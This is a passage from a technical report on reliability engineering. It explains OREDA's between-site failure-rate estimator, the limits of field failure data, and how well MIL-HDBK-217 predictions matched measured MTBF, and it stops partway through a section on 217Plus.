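*A Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Failure Count Data* (Cunha, 2025), a doctoral thesis from the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil, gives OREDA's formulas as they appear in the 2015 handbook. Suppose there are m sites, and site i has had kᵢ failures in tᵢ million hours.

**Step 1.** Pool everything for a first estimate of the mean:

λ₁ = Σkᵢ / Σtᵢ = 55/40 = 1.375

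**Step 2.** Measure how far the sites are from agreeing with it:

V = Σ (kᵢ − λ₁tᵢ)² / tᵢ

Here λ₁tᵢ is the number of failures that site i would have had at the pooled rate.

| Site | Million hours | Failures | Failures expected at 1.375 | Contribution to V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 27.5 | 15.3 |
| B | 10 | 40 | 13.75 | 68.9 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 13.75 | 7.7 |
| All | 40 | 55 | 55 | 91.9 |

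**Step 3.** Subtract what chance would produce, and convert the rest into a variance between sites. Failure counts vary even when the sites are identical, and in that case V would come out at about (m − 1)λ₁, which is 2.75 here. The remaining 89.1 must come from real differences. V adds up contributions from sites of different sizes, so a factor made from the hours turns it into a variance of the rates. With S₁ as the sum of the hours (40) and S₂ as the sum of their squares (400 + 100 + 100 = 600),

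σ² = (V − (m − 1)λ₁) × S₁ / (S₁² − S₂) = 89.1 × 40/1,000 = 3.565

The standard deviation σ is the square root of this, 1.89 per million hours.

**Step 4.** Calculate the mean again, with better weights:

wᵢ = 1 / (λ₁/tᵢ + σ²)

mean = Σ(wᵢ × kᵢ/tᵢ) / Σwᵢ

A site's weight depends on two sources of error. λ₁/tᵢ is the chance error in the site's observed rate, which falls as the hours grow. σ² measures how much the site's true rate is likely to differ from the average, and more data from that site does not reduce it. The chance error is 0.07 for site A and 0.14 for the other two, much smaller than the σ² of 3.565. The three sites therefore get almost equal weights of 33.8, 33.1 and 33.1 per cent, whereas simple pooling gave them 50, 25 and 25. The new mean is 1.66.

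When σ² is zero, the weights are proportional to the hours and the estimate equals the pooled rate, 1.375. As the variation between sites increases, σ² grows and the estimate moves towards the plain average of the three rates, 1.67.

**Step 5.** Fit a gamma distribution to the mean and the variance. The gamma is a flexible curve for quantities that cannot be negative, and it has two parameters:

α = mean²/σ² = 0.77 and β = mean/σ² = 0.465 million hours

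The first parameter, α, sets the shape of the curve. When α is below 1, the curve is highest near zero and has a long tail, so most sites have low rates and a few have very high ones. Half of all sites would have a rate below about 1.0, although the mean is 1.66. The handbook calls β the scale parameter.

**Step 6.** Read off the 5th and 95th percentiles of the gamma distribution, which any spreadsheet can compute. They are 0.04 and 5.45.

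The interval from 0.04 to 5.45 is more than eight times as wide as the pooled interval of 1.08 to 1.72 because it describes how rates vary between sites. It should contain the rates of nine sites in ten, if the gamma distribution is right. The pooled interval is a range for a single rate that all valves are supposed to share. An engineer who borrows a rate for a new plant needs the wider interval, because the new plant is another site with its own rate.

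For a valve tested yearly, the mean of 1.66 gives a PFD of 0.007, which is in the SIL 2 band. At about a quarter of sites, though, the valve's PFD would be above 0.01, which is too high for SIL 2 even without counting the sensor and the logic solver. A safety case that quotes only the mean leaves out this variation between sites.

Although the pool contains 55 failures in 40 million hours, the gamma distribution carries only as much information about a new site as a record of 0.77 failures in 0.465 million hours. Because α acts as a failure count and β as operating hours, an engineer can later update the distribution by adding the new site's failures to α and its hours to β.

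### Weak points of the estimator

The variance in step 3 can come out negative if the sites agree more closely than chance would suggest. According to Cunha, OREDA then uses the ordinary sample variance of the site rates instead, while ISO 14224 has a different rule for this case. The sample variance can be much too small. If three sites with 10 million hours each have 10, 11 and 12 failures, the sample standard deviation is 0.1 per million hours. This gives a 90 per cent interval from about 0.94 to 1.27, narrower than the 0.8 to 1.5 that simple pooling would give for the same 33 failures. It is narrower because the gamma interval describes only the spread between sites and treats the estimated mean and spread as exact, even though the agreement among the three sites may well be luck.

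An estimate from a handful of sites also depends heavily on which sites are in the pool. If the company that owns site B had never joined, the estimator would return a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of zero, because sites A and C both have a rate of 0.5. Adding site B more than triples the mean and accounts for all of the estimated spread. Real sheets can also rest on few installations, such as the eight behind the compressor data that Schulze Spüntrup and colleagues used.

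OREDA shows that failure rates vary widely between sites but does not explain why. MIL-HDBK-217 used regression to attribute differences in failure rate to temperature, quality and environment, whereas OREDA's standard deviation combines all the differences that its taxonomy does not capture. An engineer therefore cannot learn from the standard deviation what to look for at a new site.

### How the records fall short

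The estimate relies on the counts being correct, and they come from companies that volunteer and crews who have other work to do. In 2014 Total (now TotalEnergies) owed OREDA a data set of its own and also had to make up for the data Statoil had supplied on its behalf in the previous phase. If it failed to do both, it would have to leave the group and lose access to recent data. According to Clavé, who worked on the collection, Total limited it to a few types of equipment and to subsidiaries that were "best in class" in maintenance, monitoring and reporting. Staff filled in about 170 spreadsheets, and a trainee wrote a program to convert them to OREDA's format. The data covered 36 gas turbines with the machines they drive, and about 100 subsea "Christmas trees", the valve assemblies on top of wells.

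Choosing the best subsidiaries was sensible, because they had the records. But sites with good maintenance probably have fewer failures than average, which would make the pooled rate too low for an ordinary plant. These sites also report a larger share of their failures, which pushes the rate up. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

Under-reporting always makes the recorded failure rate too low. If crews log four of every five failures, the true rate is 25 per cent above the recorded one, which would be enough to move the storage tank's safety function from SIL 2 to SIL 1. Small failures are the most likely to go unrecorded. Clavé found the standard's requirements for failure events difficult to meet because somebody has to analyse every event, including the degraded and incipient ones. Selvik and Isaksen (2016), in a talk on ISO 14224, said that operating and maintenance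 people need to see more clearly what they gain from collecting data, and that cost cutting would probably hurt data quality. Uneven reporting also distorts the estimated spread between sites. A site that logs half its failures appears to have half the failure rate of an identical site that logs them all, and the estimator treats that difference as real.

The text of a maintenance record is often too vague to classify. A technician might write "valve stiff, greased and cycled, OK", which could describe a critical failure to close, a degraded valve that closed slowly, or an incipient fault noticed in passing. The person who codes the record, perhaps months later in another office, has to choose one, and only a critical failure adds to the λ that the safety case uses. In the compressor data, Schulze Spüntrup and colleagues found that "unknown" was the largest entry in the list of failed items.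 Selvik stresses in *Collection and exchange of reliability data* that collectors need to be competent and motivated, and should have the company's own experts at hand.

For safety equipment, the count of hidden failures also depends on how often crews test. A seized shutdown valve that nobody tests during the observation period adds to the hours of exposure but not to the failure count. At a site where half the valves went untested, the recorded rate would be half the true one, making the valves look more reliable than they are. A test that misses some kinds of fault has the same effect on a smaller scale.

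Topside records usually cover only two to four years of a unit's life. Companies generally do not collect early-life failures, and the publisher of the 2015 edition says the data come from the "normal steady-state operating time period". This fits the estimator's assumption of a constant rate, but three years of records cannot show whether the rate stays constant over a life of twenty or thirty years. Cunha argues that it often does not for oil and gas equipment, which is exposed to heat, vibration and corrosive fluids, and her thesis uses a rate that can rise or fall with age instead. A plant with new or very old valves may therefore have a higher failure rate than the data sheet gives.

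The equipment in the tables is also old. According to OREDA's list of sources, the data on all 131 compressors and all 88 gas turbines in the 2009 topside volume were collected between 1993 and 1999. The 2015 topside volume again reused some data from the previous edition to have enough units. The failures in the 2015 edition happened 17 to 26 years ago, on machines that may already have been in service for many years when they failed. The online service has shortened the delay, though Selvik notes the lack of good data for novel technology.

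## How far predictions have missed measured reliability

Engineers check a prediction by comparing it with the MTBF that the finished equipment achieves in tests or in use. They have published such comparisons for almost as long as MIL-HDBK-217 has existed. Peter, Das and Pecht (2015), in *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, an appendix to a US National Research Council report on defence systems, cite discrepancies from 1961 onwards. The three work at a University of Maryland centre that has developed software for a competing method, and they want the US Department of Defense to cancel the handbook. They are partisan, but they print the numbers, so readers can check their conclusions.

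### Nine radios in one test

In 1987 the US Army tested radios from nine vendors for SINCGARS, its programme for a new field radio. The radios were "non-developmental", meaning they already existed as products. Each came with a predicted MTBF based on MIL-HDBK-217. *Comparison of Electronics-Reliability Assessment Approaches* (Cushing, Mortin and colleagues, 1993) gives the results. In the table below, a ratio above 1 means the prediction was too optimistic.

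| Vendor | Predicted MTBF (hours) | Observed MTBF (hours) | Predicted ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 811 | 98 | 8.3 |
| B | 1,269 | 74 | 17 |
| C | 1,845 | 2,174 | 0.85 |
| D | 2,000 | 624 | 3.2 |
| E | 2,000 | 51 | 39 |
| F | 2,304 | 6,903 | 0.33 |
| G | 2,450 | 472 | 5.2 |
| H | 2,840 | 1,160 | 2.4 |
| I | 3,080 | 3,612 | 0.85 |

Six of the nine radios failed more often than predicted, and vendor E's failed 39 times as often. The predictions also greatly understated the differences between the radios, since observed MTBF varied by a factor of 135 and predicted MTBF by a factor of only 3.8.

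Wrong MTBFs could still be useful to a buyer if they put the radios in the right order. The rank correlation between the two columns, which would be 1 for a perfect match in order and 0 for no relation, is about 0.54. If the predictions and test results were unrelated, nine radios would still produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in seven, so the table is weak evidence that the predictions could rank the radios. In 24 of the 35 pairs with different predictions, the radio with the higher prediction was more reliable. A buyer who chose the highest prediction would have bought vendor I's radio, which came second in the test. A buyer who required a prediction of at least 2,000 hours would have rejected vendor C's radio, the third best, and kept vendor E's, which failed about once every two days of continuous use.

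Part of the error is that the predictions were generally too optimistic. With hindsight, a buyer could correct for this by dividing every prediction by 3.4, but the corrected predictions would still be wrong by a factor of 3.3 on average. Ignoring the predictions and assuming the group's typical MTBF of 575 hours for every radio would be wrong by a factor of 4.2. The predictions therefore contained only a little information about the radios.

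The published table doesn't give the number of failures, which matters most for the reliable radios. If all the vendors' radios ran for the same total time, and vendor F's failed at least once, then vendor E's failed at least 135 times, so chance cannot explain E's result. But if F's figure came from a single failure, F's true MTBF could be as low as about 1,200 hours, and the prediction of 2,304 hours may have been accurate.

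### A survey of US defence systems

Jais, Werner and Das (2013) studied a wider range of equipment. Das is also one of the critique's three authors. According to Peter and colleagues, the US Army's systems analysis agency conducted the study and asked agencies throughout the Department of Defense for the predicted and demonstrated MTBFs of their systems. The systems reported included communications devices, missile launchers, ground systems and aviation training equipment. The analysts kept only those whose predictions came purely from MIL-HDBK-217 or a method derived from it.

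Every one of those predictions was too optimistic, with a predicted MTBF between 1.2 and 218 times the demonstrated one. At a ratio of 218, a system predicted to fail once a year fails every 40 hours. The analysts also ran a rank correlation test and concluded that the predictions could not be used to compare systems.

The survey probably overstates the gap between predicted and demonstrated reliability. It covers only agencies that answered and had both values, and a programme with an unreliable system has more reason than most to count its failures carefully. Some of the demonstrated values also came from tests that may have taken place before the contractor fixed the faults they revealed. Even so, it is implausible that the average prediction was about right, because even the best one was too optimistic.

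Pandian, Das and colleagues (2018), in *A critique of reliability prediction techniques for avionics applications*, add that about half of 52 major US defence systems reported on between 2006 and 2011 failed to reach their required reliability. This is weaker evidence against the handbook, because a system can also miss its requirement when somebody ignores an accurate prediction.

### Computers and airliner equipment

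The record for commercial products looks quite different. Peter and colleagues collected 14 comparisons from earlier papers. This time the ratio is measured MTBF divided by predicted MTBF, so a number above 1 means the product did better than predicted. Bellcore is the older name of Telcordia SR-332, a telecommunications handbook whose equations resemble those of MIL-HDBK-217.

| Product | Measured MTBF (hours) | Predicted MTBF (hours) | Measured ÷ predicted |
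|---|---|---|---|
| Audio selector | 6,706 | 12,400 | 0.54 |
| Bleed air control | 28,261 | 44,000 | 0.64 |
| Hard disk (Bellcore) | | | 2.0 |
| Processor board (Bellcore) | | | 2.5 |
| Controller board (Bellcore) | | | 2.5 |
| Power supply (Bellcore) | | | 3.5 |
| PW2000 engine control | 42,000 | 10,889 | 3.9 |
| JT9D engine control | 32,000 | 8,000 | 4.0 |
| Memory board (Bellcore) | | | 5.0 |
| Spoiler control | 62,979 | 8,800 | 7.2 |
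| PC server | 15,600 | 2,070 | 7.5 |
| Office workstation | 92,000 | 7,800 | 11.8 |
| Avionics processor board | 243,902 | 20,450 | 11.9 |
| Yaw damper | 55,993 | 4,600 | 12.2 |

Twelve of the 14 products beat their predictions, typically by a factor of about four.

The text around this table is less reliable than the table. Peter and colleagues write that the workstations and servers lasted three orders of magnitude longer than predicted, but their figures give factors of 11.8 and 7.5, or about one order of magnitude. They also write that Wood and Elerath, who studied the five Bellcore items in 1994, found measured MTBFs considerably lower than predicted, but in the table the measured values are two to five times higher. Pandian and colleagues support the table in their description of what is apparently the same study, at Tandem Computers, a maker of fault-tolerant machines for banks and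 stock exchanges. They report that the measured MTBFs were always 1.5 to 5 times the predicted ones.

Across the nine products in the table with both a predicted and a measured MTBF, the rank correlation between the two is exactly zero. The bleed air control had the highest predicted MTBF of the nine and the third-lowest measured one. However, the ranking covers products that no one would choose between, such as a yaw damper and an office workstation, and the nine results come from several companies and studies.

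Tandem's prediction errors are much more consistent. Dividing all its predicted failure rates by 2.7 would have brought every product within a factor of two of its measured rate. A company that predicts failure rates for similar products in the same way seems to make roughly the same error each time, so it can correct for that error.

### Why the errors point in opposite directions

The military predictions were mostly too optimistic and the commercial ones mostly too pessimistic. Two items in the table, a yaw damper and a spoiler control, did 12 and 7 times better than predicted even though they operate in an aircraft. This is evidence against the explanation that military equipment is used in harsher conditions and the handbook underestimates the effects of heat and vibration.

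MIL-HDBK-217's quality factor better explains the errors for commercial products, because it makes a commercial chip's predicted failure rate 40 times that of a chip from the strictest military class. If commercial chips have become nearly as reliable as military ones, predictions for commercial products will be several times too pessimistic, which is about how far off they were for the server and the workstation. The Bellcore predictions were closer, which also fits, because Bellcore built its method on data from commercial telephone equipment. The quality factor doesn't explain why military systems did worse than predicted.

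Design maturity may explain some of that. The handbook's predictions are for mature designs, and the Army's figures came partly from tests of systems that may still have had faults to fix, while airlines and computer companies usually measure products that customers have used for years. But the SINCGARS radios were already existing products, and three of them beat their predictions while the other six fell short in the same test.

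Vendors also had a reason to choose favourable inputs when a prediction could win or lose a contract. Seven of the nine SINCGARS predictions lie between 1,845 and 3,080 hours. This clustering does little by itself to show that vendors adjusted their assumptions until the total looked acceptable, because honest calculations for similar radios built from similar parts would also produce similar results.

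Finally, a company whose products fail ten times as often as predicted has a reason not to publish that. The Army's survey covered other people's products, so that reason did not apply. Some of the contrast between the two tables may therefore come from who chose to publish.

The published figures are not enough to separate these explanations. The most likely mixture is an outdated penalty on commercial parts, plus unfinished designs and optimistic inputs for military equipment. The difficulty for a safety engineer is that the error can go either way. The storage tank's safety function, for example, has a PFD of 0.0092. If the logic solver's λ of 0.1 per million hours were too low by a factor of 3.2, the median error in the SINCGARS test, the total would rise to 0.0102 and the function would drop from SIL 2 to SIL 1. If the λ were too high by a factor of 12, the total would fall only to 0.0088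 and the function would stay in SIL 2.

### One piece of hardware, several handbooks

When two handbooks give different failure rates for the same board in the same conditions, it is clear even without field data that at least one is wrong. An article in the magazine Electronics Cooling gives an extreme case, a memory board with seventy 64-kilobit chips at 40°C in the mildest ground environment. Its predicted failure rate ranged from 700 FIT (an MTBF of 163 years) to 4,240,460 FIT (an MTBF of ten days), depending on the handbook.

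Predictions for memory chips have long been poor because capacity grew faster than anyone could collect data. Analysts who extended the formula in a 1970s edition to a 64-kilobit memory got an MTBF of 13 seconds. According to Pandian and colleagues, even the official complexity factor for dynamic memory fell to a twentieth of its value between revision E and revision F, which came only a few years later. An engineer who redid a prediction with the new edition could cut the predicted failure rate for the silicon by a factor of 20 without changing the design.

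The disagreements are smaller for more ordinary hardware. *A Comparison of Electronic Reliability Prediction Methodologies* (Jones and Hayes, Loughborough University, 1999) compared several handbooks with field data on commercial circuit boards and found that the predictions differed significantly from one another and from the field results. Oh and colleagues (2013) made a similar comparison for cooling fans and their control systems. As Peter and colleagues report it, the MTBFs from MIL-HDBK-217 were in error by 469 to 663 per cent, and those from Telcordia SR-332 by 70 to 300 per cent. If those percentages are relative to the measured MTBF, as in the SINCGARS data, the predictions were about six to eight times the measured value with MIL-HDBK-217 and two to four times with Telcordia SR-332.

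The handbooks do agree on some trends. Spencer (1986) calculated failure rates for a family of memory chips with four methods, from the US military, Bellcore, British Telecom and the French telecommunications research centre CNET. All four gave higher failure rates for more complex chips. Such agreement is useful to a designer choosing between two chips, though four methods with a common origin could share a mistake.

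### Mechanical and process equipment

All these comparisons concern electronics, apart from the cooling fans, and their error factors don't directly measure OREDA's accuracy. An OREDA rate is calculated directly from field failures, but it can still be badly wrong for a new site because sites differ so much. Testing OREDA would require counting failures at plants outside its data pool, using its definitions and equipment boundaries, and checking whether about nine in ten of those plants' failure rates fell inside the published interval.

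In risk analyses of process plants, the analyst is a further source of error. In ASSURANCE, a European benchmark project, several teams each analysed the risks of the same ammonia plant and arrived at very different frequencies for the same accidents. The differences must have come from the teams' choices of data, methods and assumptions. Such a benchmark measures disagreement rather than error, because serious accidents are too rare for anyone to know the plant's true rate. It does set a lower limit on the error, since if two teams' answers differ by a factor of 100, at least one must be wrong by a factor of 10 or more.

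### What defenders of the predictions reply

Because of this record, General Motors stopped using MIL-HDBK-217 in 1996, and a 2011 US Army regulation bars it from requests for bids. Yet 80 per cent of respondents to a 2008 survey by a US Navy centre still used it.

One fair objection to these comparisons is that field counts include failures the handbook doesn't cover, such as software crashes, operators' mistakes and the removal of units that turn out to be working. In two surveys that Peter and colleagues cite, parts caused only 22 and 16 per cent of the failures in electronic systems. Even if the handbook's predictions for parts were perfect, its MTBF for the whole system would therefore be about five or six times too long. That would more than explain the typical SINCGARS error, but not vendor E's factor of 39 or the factor of 218 in the Army survey.

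The same argument makes the commercial results harder to defend. The yaw damper was 12 times more reliable than predicted, presumably counting every kind of failure. If parts caused 22 per cent of those failures, the parts alone were about 55 times more reliable than the handbook's rates implied.

A safety case also has to account for failures that aren't caused by faulty parts. A shutdown function that fails because of bad wiring leaves a tank just as unprotected as one that fails because of a bad transistor. IEC 61508 lets engineers deal with design faults separately, so they can use a parts-only rate in the argument as long as they don't present it as the failure rate of the whole function.

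The most common defence is that predictions serve to compare designs, so their absolute accuracy hardly matters. Economou, of the network equipment maker Brocade, makes this case in *The Merits and Limitations of Reliability Predictions*, a 2004 conference paper. He accepts that the predictions are inaccurate and says that products often turn out several times more reliable than predicted. He suspects that some critics are promoting their own methods, but allows that they may also be right. In his view, a prediction is most valuable while the design exists only on paper, when it costs little and there is nothing to test. Its value falls once prototypes exist.

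Using predictions for comparison is sensible, but Economou also recommends them for other purposes. Of the nine uses he lists, three are comparative: improving a design, trading one option against another, and benchmarking competitors. The other six, which include setting warranty periods, estimating repair costs and stocking spare parts, all need the actual number of failures. In his own example, a company with 1,000 units in the field and a predicted MTBF of 500,000 hours should expect about 18 failures a year. If the product achieved four times the predicted MTBF, like a typical item in the commercial table, the company would see four or five failures and most of the spares it had stocked would go unused.

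The evidence that predictions help in comparing vendors is poor. The SINCGARS predictions correlated only weakly with measured reliability, and the Army survey found no usable ranking. Each vendor presumably made its own assumptions, whereas Economou insists on one consistent procedure for everybody. The order might have come out better if a single analyst had made all nine SINCGARS predictions. But a buyer who collects predictions from bidders usually gets ones based on different assumptions, as the Army presumably did.

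Neither study tested comparisons within one design, such as swapping a chip or lowering a voltage on an otherwise unchanged board. The defence is most plausible for these comparisons, because errors in the environment or quality factors largely cancel when both versions share them. The comparison can still be wrong if the change affects something the formulas omit, as Electronics Cooling describes in the case of the US Army's Comanche helicopter. Predictions based on MIL-HDBK-217 led its designers to limit the chips' junction temperature to 65°C, which at one point required cooling the electronics to as low as −40°C. The resulting temperature swings were known to cause standing water and new kinds of failure. The handbook's formula still rated the colder design as better, because it predicts fewer failures at a lower steady temperature and has no term for the swings.

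Economou also argues that predictions are more accurate for systems with many parts because the errors average out, which is true if the errors are independent. If each of 100 similar parts has a rate that is wrong by about 50 per cent in a random direction, the total is wrong by only about 5 per cent. But if the analyst picks the wrong environment and so makes every transistor's rate six times too high, the total for the transistors is also six times too high. The large errors in the two tables look more like this kind of shared error.

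The risk analyst Joseph Fragola has argued that generic data remain usable if the analyst puts an uncertainty band around them instead of treating them as exact. This is hard to object to in principle, and OREDA's intervals already work this way. For MIL-HDBK-217, the difficulty is finding a basis for the band. Morris, one of the handbook's proponents, wrote in 1990 that "no statistical confidence intervals should be associated with the overall model results", because the data were so fragmentary and the models involved so much extrapolation.

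The band could instead be based on how far past predictions missed. If the nine SINCGARS ratios follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a radio with a predicted MTBF of 2,000 hours has a nine-in-ten chance of an actual MTBF between about 50 and 7,500 hours. The upper limit is 150 times the lower, a range wider than two whole SIL bands, and it makes no allowance for the small sample of nine radios. The worst system in the Army survey would still fall far outside it. Attaching this band would state the prediction's uncertainty honestly, but the result would be close to useless for a safety case that has to show SIL 2.

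Bedford and colleagues suggest a band that doesn't depend on past misses. They write the failure rate as λ(e), where e stands for the design, construction, environment and use of the equipment, and E for all the combinations that the designer intends to allow. The rate then lies in the interval

[min λ(e), max λ(e)], for e in E.

It does not always make sense to assign probabilities to the values inside a failure-rate interval, because some of them depend on what people decide to do. For example, if a valve fails often only in dirty fluid, the operator can lower the top of the interval by forbidding dirty fluid, without any new failure data.

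## Why the predictions miss, and what the successors changed

MIL-HDBK-217's predicted failure rates are sometimes too low and sometimes too high, so no single fault can explain all the errors. Critics have found several faults, some that lower the prediction and some that raise it.

### Failure rates change with age

MIL-HDBK-217 gives nearly every part one failure rate for its whole life, but many of the processes that destroy parts cause failures at a rate that changes with age. The rate can fall early in life and rise late, as in the bathtub curve.

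Engineers often describe both cases with the Weibull distribution. As long as failures are rare, the expected number of failures per unit up to age t is (t/η)^k, where η sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls with age if k is lower and rises if k is higher. An engineer who applies the first year's failure rate to a ten-year life will predict ten times as many failures as in the first year. If k is 0.5, ten years bring only 3.2 times as many, so the prediction is about three times too high. If k is 2, they bring 100 times as many, and the prediction is ten times too low.

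Peter and colleagues cite tests from 1961 in which the failure rates of electronic systems fell with age, and semiconductor tests from 1971 in which the rates kept falling for many thousands of hours. Defenders of the constant rate called such results anomalies or lengthened the assumed early-failure period to fit them. Bellcore extended it to 10,000 hours and the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) to 100,000. Few cars run for 100,000 hours, so by SAE's figure most cars' electronics would never reach the flat part of the bathtub curve, where the failure rate is constant.

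Failure rates may have looked constant in early data because the data were so mixed. Electronics Cooling lists equipment of different ages, accidents, botched repairs and faulty records of operating hours. When rising and falling rates are combined in such a mixture, the overall rate can be nearly constant.

A constant failure rate may still be a tolerable approximation for parts that a good manufacturer has screened well. Kosinski, Schow and colleagues (2024) write in *Reliability Guidelines on Failure Rates for Space Electrical, Electromechanical, and Electronic (EEE) Parts*, an Aerospace Corporation guide, that wear-out has historically not been a problem for electronic parts, even on 15-year satellite missions, though they are less sure about new technologies. The constant-rate assumption also cannot explain much of the SINCGARS result, because it should have shifted the predictions for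 nine similar radios in one test by similar amounts.

### Most failures do not start with a part

The surveys that showed parts causing only 22 and 16 per cent of failures also broke down the other causes. Denson published one in 1998, and Pecht and Nash the other in 1994. As Peter and colleagues report them, the shares in per cent are:

| Cause | Denson | Pecht and Nash |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | 22 | 16 |
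| Design | 9 | 21 |
| Manufacturing | 15 | 18 |
| External causes | 12 | not given |
| Software, management and other | 22 | 17 |
| Total listed | 80 | 72 |

Some of the missing 20 and 28 per cent may be units in which repairers found nothing wrong, which Electronics Cooling describes as common.

Adding up the failure rates of individual parts leaves out some kinds of failure. In a typical case at Westinghouse, a radio-frequency amplifier short-circuited because a wire's insulation had rubbed through against the package as the temperature rose and fell. This could have happened even if every part in the amplifier had been perfect. Other failures begin when somebody seats a chip badly in its socket, damages it in storage or chooses the wrong component for the job.

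Multiplying the parts total by a fixed factor would not reliably account for these failures, because the right factor has changed a great deal. In 1971, parts caused about half of the failures in some aircraft electronics, so doubling the total would have been enough. With the shares in the table, the factor would be 4.5 or 6. By 1990, a study of aircraft electronics with two to eight years of service had found that parts caused almost none of the failures, so no factor would have been large enough.

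The factor also depends on how well each company designs and assembles its products, which the parts list does not show. The SINCGARS vendors used similar parts, but some built much better radios, which probably explains why the predictions were so close together while the radios themselves differed by a factor of 135.

### Surroundings that the categories leave out

The handbook describes a part's surroundings with a steady temperature and one of 14 categories. Its part models have no input for humidity, vibration, or the size and frequency of temperature swings. These conditions matter a great deal for solder joints. Peter and colleagues find few reports of solder failing from steady heat alone, but many of it cracking under temperature cycling, vibration, bending and drops. In Notice 2, the US Department of Defense added a separate model for the joints of surface-mounted parts, which are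 soldered directly onto the face of the board. That model does include the size and frequency of temperature swings.

The environment factors are also doubtful on statistical grounds. The regression behind the handbook assumed that quality and environment varied independently, but Nicholls (2007), in *New Reliability Prediction Methodology Incorporates Field and Test Experience*, explains that the military put its best parts in the harshest places, while commercial parts mostly went into mild ones.

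Suppose the records cover only top-grade parts in fighters and commercial parts in offices, and the parts in fighters fail twice as often. An environment factor of 4 fits these records if top-grade parts have half the failure rate of commercial ones, and a factor of 20 fits if they have a tenth of the rate. The predicted rate for a commercial part in a fighter is therefore either 4 or 20 times the office rate, and we cannot tell from the records which is right. Real records were not this one-sided, but the same problem may have contributed to the handbook's large multiplier for commercial chips.

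### Old data for new parts

Nobody can fit a model to a part's failures until customers have used the part for some time. According to Peter and colleagues, new devices had no model in the handbook for about their first five to eight years, and the models for connectors and some other parts went more than 20 years without an update. Manufacturers typically replace a computer or phone with a new version after two to five years, so many of the parts inside leave the market before the handbook covers them.

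Applying an old model to a newer part can be worse than having no model. The formula that gave a 64-kilobit memory an MTBF of 13 seconds was in revision B, from 1973, when a chip held about 4 kilobits. Actual 64-kilobit chips in common use lasted many orders of magnitude longer. The handbook's editors issued revision C in 1979 partly to repair the memory model, but Peter and colleagues call the repair inadequate.

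A formula that fits small chips well can still be badly wrong for large ones. Suppose the data show that a 4-kilobit chip fails twice as often as a 2-kilobit one. This is consistent with a failure rate proportional to the number of bits, but also with one that doubles with every 2 kilobits added. Under the first formula, a 64-kilobit chip fails 16 times as often as a 4-kilobit one. Under the second, it fails about a billion times as often.

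An engineer can use the closest part the handbook covers instead of extrapolating. This usually overstates the failure rate, because newer parts tend to be more reliable than their predecessors. The handbook's chip-package models are based on two package types that designers have rarely chosen since 2003, and it has no model for lithium-ion batteries or for the insulated-gate transistors that switch power in many modern machines.

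### Physics of failure

Physics of failure, the main rival approach, predicts a product's life from the ways it could break rather than from counts of past failures. The engineer lists possible failures, such as a cracked joint or a corroded contact, and works out the stress at each place where one could happen. A formula for each failure mechanism then gives a time to failure, and the engineer takes the shortest time as the product's life.

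For solder that expands and contracts with temperature, the usual formula is the Coffin–Manson relation. In its simplest form,

N = A × (ΔT)^(−n)

where N is the number of temperature cycles to failure, ΔT is the size of the swing, and A and n depend on the material and the shape of the joint. For solder, n is often near 2.

Suppose the joints in the storage tank's logic solver crack after 1,000 cycles between 0°C and 100°C in a test chamber. In a cabinet where the temperature swings by 20°C between day and night, each cycle does (20/100)², or a twenty-fifth, of the damage, so the joints should last 25,000 days, or 68 years. With a daily swing of 40°C, they should last 17 years. They should last about two years if the equipment goes through that 40°C swing eight times a day because it keeps switching on and off. MIL-HDBK-217's part models would give the same failure rate for all three cabinets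 if the steady temperature and the category were the same. Only its separate model for surface-mounted joints would account for the swings.

This tells a designer what to change, but it needs much more information. The engineer has to know the materials, dimensions and actual temperatures, and needs a good value for n. If n were 1.5 instead of 2, the 68 years would become 31, and if it were 2.5, they would become 153. Manufacturers also keep some of the necessary data secret. In the late 1980s researchers developed chip models that needed the defect density and yield of the production line, but the models never entered the handbook because companies would not release those figures.

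The result also differs in kind from the number a safety case needs. A predicted joint life of 17 years is a good reason to replace the logic solver after ten, but it does not give the probability that a badly made joint will fail in year three, because the formula describes joints without defects. To get a PFD, the engineer still needs a rate for early and random failures, and a way to combine the many mechanisms that act on one board at once. Peter and colleagues acknowledge that stresses and mechanisms are difficult to combine, and say that calibration with accelerated tests can partly reduce the errors.

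They still call physics of failure "scientifically superior" to constant-rate models. That is a fair judgement of the theory, but they give no comparison of its predictions with field results like the ones they use against MIL-HDBK-217.

The idea of using physical models of failure is almost as old as the handbook. The US Air Force's Rome Air Development Center co-sponsored the first symposium on it in 1962 and later took charge of the handbook's revision B. By then, engineers had dismissed the physical models as too complex and unrealistic, and the revision left them out.

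### Telcordia SR-332

The successors to MIL-HDBK-217 mostly kept its method and tried to fix particular faults. Telcordia SR-332 is the closest to it. Its part formula is still a base rate multiplied by factors for quality, electrical stress and temperature, and the rate is still constant after the first year. But the environment factor applies to a whole unit instead of to each part. SR-332 also gives an upper 90 per cent confidence limit, which MIL-HDBK-217 does not.

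The more important change is that users can include their own evidence. Isograph, a software vendor, lists three methods on its page *Telcordia SR-332*: a parts count alone, a parts count combined with laboratory tests, and one combined with field records. In the last two, the handbook's rate gets less weight as the user's own data grow. A separate multiplier, which depends on how long the manufacturer has burned in the parts, covers the extra failures in a product's first year.

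The current edition of SR-332 is Issue 4, which Kosinski and colleagues date to 2016. They describe SR-332 as "less conservative (implying more accurate)" than MIL-HDBK-217, but a lower predicted failure rate is not necessarily more accurate. Lower predictions would have been more accurate for Tandem's computers, which failed even less often than their Bellcore predictions, but less accurate for the systems in the US Army's survey, where every prediction was already too optimistic.

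### 217Plus

217Plus came out in 2006 from the Reliability Information Analysis Center, which the US Department of Defense funded. It replaced a software tool called PRISM. Nicholls, who worked at the centre, argues that multiplying factors together gives absurd results when all of them are high or all are low. 217Plus therefore adds up separate failure rates for separate causes:

λp = λo × πo + λe × πe + λc × πc + λi + λsj × πsj

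The terms stand for operation, environment, temperature or power cycling, induced damage such as static discharge, and solder joints. Each π multiplies only its own term. For a part with a base rate of 0.04 failures per million hours, a temperature factor of 5 and an environment factor of 10, multiplying the base rate by both factors gives 2.0. If the base rate is split equally between operation and environment, adding the terms gives 0.02 × 5 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.3.

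The system model then adjusts the total with "process grades", which are scores for how well the company handles design, manufacturing, parts quality, management and three other areas. The grades are meant to cover failures that do not start with a part. Another factor lowers the rate for parts made in later years, on the assumption that past improvement continues.

Nicholls compares the results for a circuit card with 240 parts, working at 70°C. All rates are failures per million operating hours.

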